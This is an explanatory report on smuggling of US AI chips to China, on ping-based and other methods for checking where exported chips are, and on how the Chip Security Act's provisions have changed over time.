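# Location checks on exported US AI chips and the Chip Security Act

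## Why the United States wants to check where exported AI chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking where exported AI chips are. Data centres use these processors by the thousand to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and its rival AMD designs some of the rest. US rules forbid the sale of the most advanced ones to China without a licence, but many have reached China anyway. The kind of check the bill proposes is called location verification, which means any procedure that gives evidence of where an exported chip is or is not.

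### What the export rules cover

The Commerce Department first put controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, citing national security, and tightened them a year later. As Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts, in April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to stay within the earlier limits, and it lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. McGuire criticises this decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

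Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under export controls. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that a seller needs a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a November 2026 rule also requires a licence if exporters know that the chips will go into a foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to such companies.

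The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. To get a BIS licence, an exporter declares what it is sending, how much, where, to whom and for what purpose, and the licence covers only that. Moving a chip afterwards to a place or user that the rules do not allow is called diversion. Many of the chips that end up in China go first to countries that the controls do not affect, so the first sale can be lawful and the breach can occur later, when the chips are moved on.

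### How a chip gets away from its seller

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants Nvidia chips. A contract manufacturer outside the United States makes them, so US officers may have little chance to see them in transit. Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mounts them in servers. The server builder may sell the servers straight to the data centre or to a distributor. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with final customers, so they sell the servers to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world, and one of those sells them to the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes all of these routes, as well as direct purchase from Nvidia.

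Nvidia knows its own customer, but two or three sales later it depends on what other firms choose to report. The law puts little pressure on it to look further. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but to trace a chip through the reseller, investigators would need its books and perhaps a visit to its premises, which is hard to arrange without help from the government of the country concerned.

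Smugglers use this chain in at least two ways. In the simpler one, the buyer is a shell company. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000. In one prosecution, the Department of Justice alleges that three defendants bought servers from a California company in the names of Thai firms, with China as the real destination.

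The other way, which needs more capital, is to set up a real cloud business in a third country, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, install some of the hardware and send the rest to China. This is much harder to spot, because the customer exists and has a data centre. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has been suspected of doing this. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has found that the missing processors, roughly 50,000, went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

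In the largest case so far, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US AI technology to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The sales manager was a fugitive when the indictment became public, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

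### How many chips have reached China

The Super Micro plea makes it hard to maintain, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did in 2025, that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Prosecutors are still bringing new cases. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The total size of the trade is much less certain.

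The most recently circulated figure comes from *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The interview cites "one estimate", without naming it, that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Two published estimates are close to that number but use different units. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, has a median of 466,000 chips for those two years. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The ChinaTalk median in actual chips is 378,000.

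Both build on an earlier model. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) tried to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. They modelled the shell-company and cloud-company routes separately. They gave each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range based on reported cases, and had a computer draw values from those ranges many times. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied roughly 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

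Epoch AI approached the same quantity from two ends. On the export side it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, marked the total down for allegations that may be false or overstated, and marked it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. On the Chinese side it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Blending the two produced 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI also set its results beside the older ones:

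| Model | Years | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three medians are similar, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took parts of its seller model from CNAS. All three estimates also extrapolate from detected cases, and nobody knows what share of the total those cases make up. A count of 100,000 known chips would imply 125,000 diverted chips if investigators and journalists find 80 per cent of them, and a million if they find 10 per cent. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate is 10 to 80 per cent, with a median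 of 25 per cent. That median is a guess, though perhaps a sensible one, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The known cases also provide limited evidence. Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed case is a gap in an inventory, and the Super Micro case is a prosecution in which two of the three defendants have not been convicted. Epoch AI notes that the Super Micro prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages of the indictment suggest that most of the servers in the case did.

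Customs records offer evidence of smuggling that does not depend on anyone getting caught. According to a September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of roughly $3 billion. However, two countries' customs statistics often disagree for other reasons, so the gap supports the case for large-scale smuggling but does not show how many chips were smuggled. Taken together, the evidence makes a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips likely, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 200,000 from a million.

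### What BIS can check today

According to Feldgoise, BIS works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary reports of their own breaches, and visits to customers abroad. These sources have produced cases. He also points out that no enforcement agency could stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and break up the large rings.

The paper trail is the cheapest of these sources. Before goods leave, the exporter files the shipment details electronically, and BIS can compare that filing with the licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the destination warehouse's receipt. The comparison fails if a document is forged or the buyer conceals its owners. Even accurate records go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings record how much a customer has received over time, but that the general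 record-keeping rules do not require a log of what is in the building now. BIS does require such logs from one special class of approved data centres.

An end-use visit checks more directly where the chips are. An officer goes to the site, compares serial numbers with the records and sees whether the machines are there. Each visit takes staff and travel, and it establishes only where the chips were that day. Visits can also fail to detect fraud. According to the Super Micro indictment, members of the scheme deceived a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China.

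In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, according to Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. The authorities tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, according to Reuters' sources quoted in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Such trackers can help build a case against a suspect, but they can't help with a shipment that nobody suspects, and a tracker in the packaging can't show where the chips are once they have been unpacked.

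BIS has not had the money for more visits and investigations. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, its total budget was $191 million a year, less than a thirteenth of the value of the goods in the Super Micro case. They put the export enforcement share at $55 million and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The enforcement money has to cover every controlled product and restricted destination, including Russia. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5 per cent of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

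The administration has since changed direction, asking Congress for $313 million for BIS for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the larger sum would leave BIS short of money, and that outdated technology is part of the problem. BIS also has too few staff, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg article summarised in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). These shortages delay licences for lawful exporters too, so moving staff out of licensing would not solve much.

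Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips will end up after the first export. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed location verification, which would use the chip itself as a source of evidence about where it is after it is sold.

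## How a chip's location can be checked, and how well

In the leading proposal for checking an AI chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a very quick reply can only have come from nearby. The timed message is called a ping, and the method is called ping-based or delay-based location verification. Network researchers have estimated the positions of ordinary computers from such delays since at least 2001. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using the method on AI chips.

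### Timing a signed reply

The exchange has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature against its record for that chip and notes how many milliseconds the exchange took.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

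The signing step is a form of cryptographic attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key it holds. Because the signature depends on both the key and the random number, nobody can produce it without the key, and the chip can't prepare it before the number arrives. The signature therefore shows which chip answered and that the answer is fresh. Advanced AI chips already contain such keys. Avellar and Grunewald think that chip makers could add the rest by updating the firmware, the chip's built-in software.

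The last step needs only one line of arithmetic:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if a landmark server in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 900 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

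A reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre and at least 13 in a vacuum, so any reply faster than 13 milliseconds rules China out. For a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, the minimum through fibre is 3 milliseconds. That leaves a comfortable margin for delays from indirect cable routes, busy network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km from the landmark, within a circle that includes all of Malaysia and much of China. It might be in Guangzhou, or in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection. A short delay can therefore show that a chip hasn't been diverted, but a long one only gives BIS a reason to measure again, perhaps from another landmark, and then to ask the owner for an explanation.

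More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to lie within the permitted distance of every one of them. Researchers can also estimate the chip's most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one technique, which uses past measurements from each landmark to map where a chip with a given delay probably is, then picks the place that best fits all the maps. This estimate is more precise but less certain because, unlike the physical limit on distance, it depends on the network behaving much as it did before.

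Brass and Aarne put the precision of delay-based methods at 10 km to 1,000 km. CSET's best-case figure is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. This often doesn't matter for export controls. Brass and Aarne thought that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world still needed research, but that a way to show a chip is not in a restricted country was worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

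Ruling out China is harder the closer a chip is to the Chinese border. It is easier in Singapore, which is far from China, than in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the border. Even a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out China with certainty, and signing the reply could use up that time. Checks near the border would therefore have to rely on probable positions or other evidence.

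### Why not GPS

Satellite positioning is far more precise than a timed ping. Brass and Aarne put the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres, and that of methods using nearby phone masts or wifi routers at 50 to 500 metres. But a GPS receiver needs a clear satellite signal, and AI chips sit in metal racks inside large buildings, which can block it. The mast and wifi methods would probably require an antenna on the chip, while a timed ping probably needs no new hardware.

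The methods also differ in what the checker has to take on trust. A GPS device works out its own position and reports it, whereas with a ping the server measures the delay itself. Brass and Aarne consider GPS reports, and those based on masts and routers, too easy to falsify to be the only evidence. Such reports might be enough for a company that is closely supervised and would lose a great deal if caught, but not for someone with a strong motive to cheat.

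### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

The older alternative is an on-site visit, where an inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers. After the deception that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the credentials of the people who meet them and to make sure that the machines work. The strongest confirmation they suggest is a signed reply from a chip that is switched on, so attestation would be useful even during an on-site visit.

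Video checks cost less than visits. Fixed cameras can film the racks, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera while a remote auditor gives instructions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. A video is easier to fake than a visit, and AI-generated video has made faking easier still, so Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to make unpredictable requests during the session. They also warn that inspectors can confirm a declared inventory and still miss undeclared items, citing the IAEA, whose early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

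A third possibility is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. A chip that is already in China would be hard to bring back in that time. If a tenth of a large company's chips were missing and BIS requested 30 at random, there would be about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) that the company could not produce at least one of them.

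Removing chips from working servers would inconvenience owners, though data centres already do this when hardware fails. Staff at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications replaced about 0.45 per cent a year in a fleet of 1,056 A100 and H100 processors. BIS could lend owners a spare while it examines the original. The larger burden would fall on the government, which would need a central register of who owns which chip, secure storage at its foreign posts and staff who can tell whether a returned chip is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

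Inventory records are the least demanding check for everyone involved, but the chips' owner usually writes them. They are most useful as a list to compare with the results of another check.

### Which methods hold up

Two studies from 2026 compare these methods. Avellar and Grunewald rated each method for effectiveness and for how much access it requires. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen passed a method only if it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised their results in his interview with Tavenner. In the table below, the two middle columns give Avellar and Grunewald's ratings and the last column gives CSET's result.

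| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Passes all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Returning sampled chips | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Inventory tools | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| GPS, or position from nearby networks | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Timed pings | High | Not invasive | Yes |

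The studies reach similar conclusions about pings and on-site inspections but differ on returned chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, while CSET gives what it calls mail-in inspections a failing grade on security. This is partly because they set different standards. Avellar and Grunewald value a method that some people can evade if it makes smuggling more expensive, whereas in CSET's framework a single serious weakness is enough to fail. Avellar and Grunewald's version also includes a register, a tight deadline and trained staff, which provide much of its security. BIS is short of money and people, so it might well end up with a weaker version, and CSET's rating seems safer to plan around.

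CSET also compared the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. With so many scenarios, this result is unlikely to depend on one guess about a price or a smuggling rate, although all the scenarios share the model's simplifications. A plausible reason for the result is that the cost of inspections rises with every visit, whereas a network of servers costs much the same to run whether it checks a thousand chips or a million.

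The published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro case alone. Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip makers to build the system, and the expense would be minor for those companies.

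Inspections are still useful, because a ping can show that something is wrong but it takes a person on site to seize a server or question a manager. Feldgoise and his colleagues would keep physical inspections for following up leads. They also recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement, with continuous pings, occasional video checks, and visits where the risk is high or a result looks odd.

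### What companies have built so far

A working prototype of ping-based verification exists for Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. The prototype is good evidence that an existing chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work for hundreds of thousands of chips behind many different companies' networks, especially when some of the chips' owners want the checks to fail.

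Nvidia's own product is further along, but it shows Nvidia a chip's location only if the operator signs up, as PC Guide points out. The company introduced the opt-in software in December 2025 for monitoring large numbers of its processors. According to TechSpot, the customer installs and manages a small program that sends readings to an online dashboard, which shows the equipment's health and physical location. Nvidia says the program signs its evidence with certificates held on the device. The service is now called Fleet Intelligence, and it is free.

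A signature proves which chip is responding but not where it is, so location needs separate evidence. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a check based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized MIT Technology Review's reporting.

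While the software was voluntary, it could do little against smugglers, who had no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI processors) outside the United States. Customers can use its records in BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Some sellers may welcome the tool. A sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub said the company would adopt it if this helps its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

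The new requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to buy in bulk and send part of the hardware to China. It is less clear whether it would affect a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never rents anything out. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool so far monitors more than 100,000 processors, comparable to the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia supports the attestation feature only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, according to reporting that Voltgrid News cites. That would leave out the H100 and H200, which are older but still very useful for AI.

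### What a timed reply can't cover

A chip can respond to a ping only when it is running and connected to a network. A ping-based system would therefore not detect if a chip were diverted while boxed for shipping from the factory to the data centre, or moved while its owner had it switched off.

The usual reply is that a chip's failure to report is also evidence. Brass and Aarne include chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those that regulators should investigate. If buyers had to have their chips reporting within, say, 60 days of delivery, regulators would notice when a shipment disappeared on the way because none of its chips would report. This reasoning seems right, but the rule would produce false alarms, because data centres open late, spare parts sit in warehouses and chips break. BIS would also learn only that chips were missing, not where they had gone. An investigation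 would be worthwhile for a batch of 5,000 silent chips but probably not for three.

Some data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet, usually for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says companies could use periodic on-site audits there instead of remote checks. This exception is reasonable if there are few such sites. If many buyers asked for it, the government or the companies would again have to pay for inspections, and CSET's finding about cost suggests that they would get less for their money.

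The procedure also depends on each secret key staying inside its chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, regard this as a real weakness when someone else has physical possession of the hardware. They propose recognising each chip by measurable peculiarities of its hardware. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of the chips. A real system would have to tell apart far more chips, after years of wear, so the method is promising but not yet a replacement for keys.

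The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, because a measurement is unreliable if the wrong people control the server that makes it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the servers, place many of them near countries where the risk of diversion is high, and register each chip to a particular site so that a strange result stands out. Brass and Aarne accept that a technically advanced adversary could still manipulate the results, but they expect a register to make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state.

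Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a Malaysian data centre whose chips all pass the check. Customer checks and the November 2026 licensing rule on remote access are meant to prevent that.

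## What the Chip Security Act would require, step by step

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. The House bill had eight original sponsors, four from each party (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

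The bill has changed a lot since then and is not yet law. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill, but had not released the wording. The earlier versions are the best available guide to what the new version may contain.

### The 2025 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which it identifies by their numbers on the export control list. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that verifies the location of every covered product. Each product would need the mechanism before anyone could export it, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The bill defines the mechanism broadly as any software,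 firmware, hardware or physical security measure. It does not mention pings, and Commerce could choose any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

An exporter holding a licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location or had gone to a different user. The same would apply to tampering, including attempts to fool the location check.

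Commerce and the Defense Department would then have a year to study what else to build into chips. They would have to look at ways to prevent tampering, to check what kind of computing a chip is doing ("workload verification"), and to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illicitly, which could mean slowing it down or switching it off. If Commerce judged any of these functions appropriate, it would have to make them compulsory within two more years.

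The Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of covered chips, with the location and current user of each, and to make licence holders supply the information. BIS mostly lacks such a list today.

The sponsors presented these requirements partly as a bargain. According to the bill's opening section, if the United States could detect smuggling better, it could relax some controls and send larger shipments to more partner countries. Commerce would have to report to Congress on where that might be possible, but the bill would not require it to relax any controls.

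### How the bill changed

A replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), was circulating within ten weeks. The draft, dated 15 July, let companies comply in several ways, including a ping. Huizenga also drafted an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to add the bill to the previous year's NDAA, but Congress did not enact the amendment.

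The bill advanced again on 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The vote came a week after the indictment in the Super Micro case (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country that exports advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

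On 28 June 2026 Huizenga offered a further revision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the new defence bill. The table compares this revision with the original bill and the March text. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, and *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) describes it.

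| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification by any feasible technique | Audits, company attestations, pings or other methods | Audits, company attestations, pings or other methods |
| Limit on the requirement | None beyond feasibility | "To the maximum extent practicable" | Must be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
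| Who must give Commerce information | Licence holders | Also unlicensed firms that make, sell or transfer the chips | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips |

The biggest change is that the later texts offer a choice of methods, so a company could comply without its chips ever sending a signal. The first option in the June amendment is a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the chips are supposed to be. The second is a company attestation, a formal statement that the firm can account for all the chips it controls. A US-headquartered firm or its subsidiary, such as an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia, could make one if it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

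Any other firm that Commerce considers reliable could too. The amendment is loosely drafted, because its condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered firms and their subsidiaries. For a foreign cloud company, the only explicit safeguard is Commerce's judgment that the company is reliable.

The third option is ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server. The fourth is any other method or combination of methods that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern include countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce adds.

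Commerce would decide which methods to accept, and it could set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might require pings from a little-known reseller's customers in Malaysia but accept an attestation from Microsoft, which would focus the checks on riskier buyers. But this discretion would also let a reluctant department accept attestations from nearly everyone, and the current administration has been loosening some chip controls while Congress tries to tighten them.

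The June amendment also makes it optional for Commerce to require further mechanisms it finds appropriate, changing the original bill's "shall" to "may". It drops workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the list of subjects to study, though a general clause would still let Commerce examine any method of preventing unauthorised use.

The other duty is reporting. Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to notify BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place, after they have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. If Commerce used this power, the duty would be stronger than the original one, which depends on a company obtaining "credible information" of diversion. A reseller who never asks questions may never obtain such information, but would still have to report a chip that stopped responding to checks.

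The June amendment adds a waiver that was not in the original bill. Commerce could suspend any requirement if it found all three of the following: that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export control powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand. The most likely case for a waiver is one in which a foreign rival sells plenty of unmonitored AI chips and the US rule mainly drives customers to that rival.

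The amendment also covers fewer products. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, and it leaves out ordinary central processors and most networking chips. It also excludes gaming cards, including some powerful enough for AI work. The new requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would mostly not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. Commerce could still use its separate power to verify the location of chips already exported.

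Finally, the amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. These clauses do not forbid Commerce from seeking such functions under another law, and a neighbouring clause preserves its other enforcement powers.

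### The timetable

Suppose the president signs a defence bill containing the June wording on 31 December 2026. The deadlines would be:

- **29 July 2027** (210 days): Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require.
- **27 September 2027** (270 days): Commerce publishes a proposed rule.
- **31 December 2027** (one year): Commerce issues the final rule and imposes the requirement.
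- **31 December 2028** (two years): Commerce completes its first review of possible enhancements.
- **31 December 2030**: the last date for requiring any enhancement that comes out of the first review.

With the same signing date, the original bill would have required location verification by 29 June 2027, about six months earlier.

The early deadlines in the June schedule are tight. Commerce would have 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule and then 95 days to collect comments, consult other departments and finish the rule. It would also have to work out how the checks could operate in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. BIS is already short of staff, and the amendment contains no penalty for missing a deadline. Exporters that broke the new rules would face penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the controls.

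Three more annual reviews would follow the first. The last would be due at the end of 2031, so an enhancement identified then might not become mandatory until the end of 2033.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to spend $12 million on extra staff from 2026 to 2031 under the March text. CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports. The estimate does not list inspecting data centres or running landmark servers among their tasks. If Commerce relied on audits and sent its own officers to do them, the bill would cost the government more.

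CBO also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold in the law on such mandates. This estimate covers only the duty of unlicensed firms to hand over requested information, which CBO expects them to have readily available. It excludes the cost of security mechanisms such as audits or pings, because no exporter is entitled to a licence and a new condition on getting one does not legally count as a mandate.

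### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description.

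Foster co-leads the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with the existing prototype and with Nvidia's decision to require some foreign customers to use its own monitoring software. Location checks therefore seem feasible, though pings are untested on a large scale.

The June amendment, like the original bill, allows only techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the bill becomes law. When Commerce writes its rule, companies could therefore argue that pings were not ready by that day. They would have a harder time arguing that the whole bill is unworkable, because it now allows audits and attestations, which many firms already know how to do.

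Other critics worry about sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. Even a foreign buyer with nothing to hide may well prefer a chip that reports to nobody over one that reports to an American company. Checks also add paperwork for honest customers, and CBO expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill.

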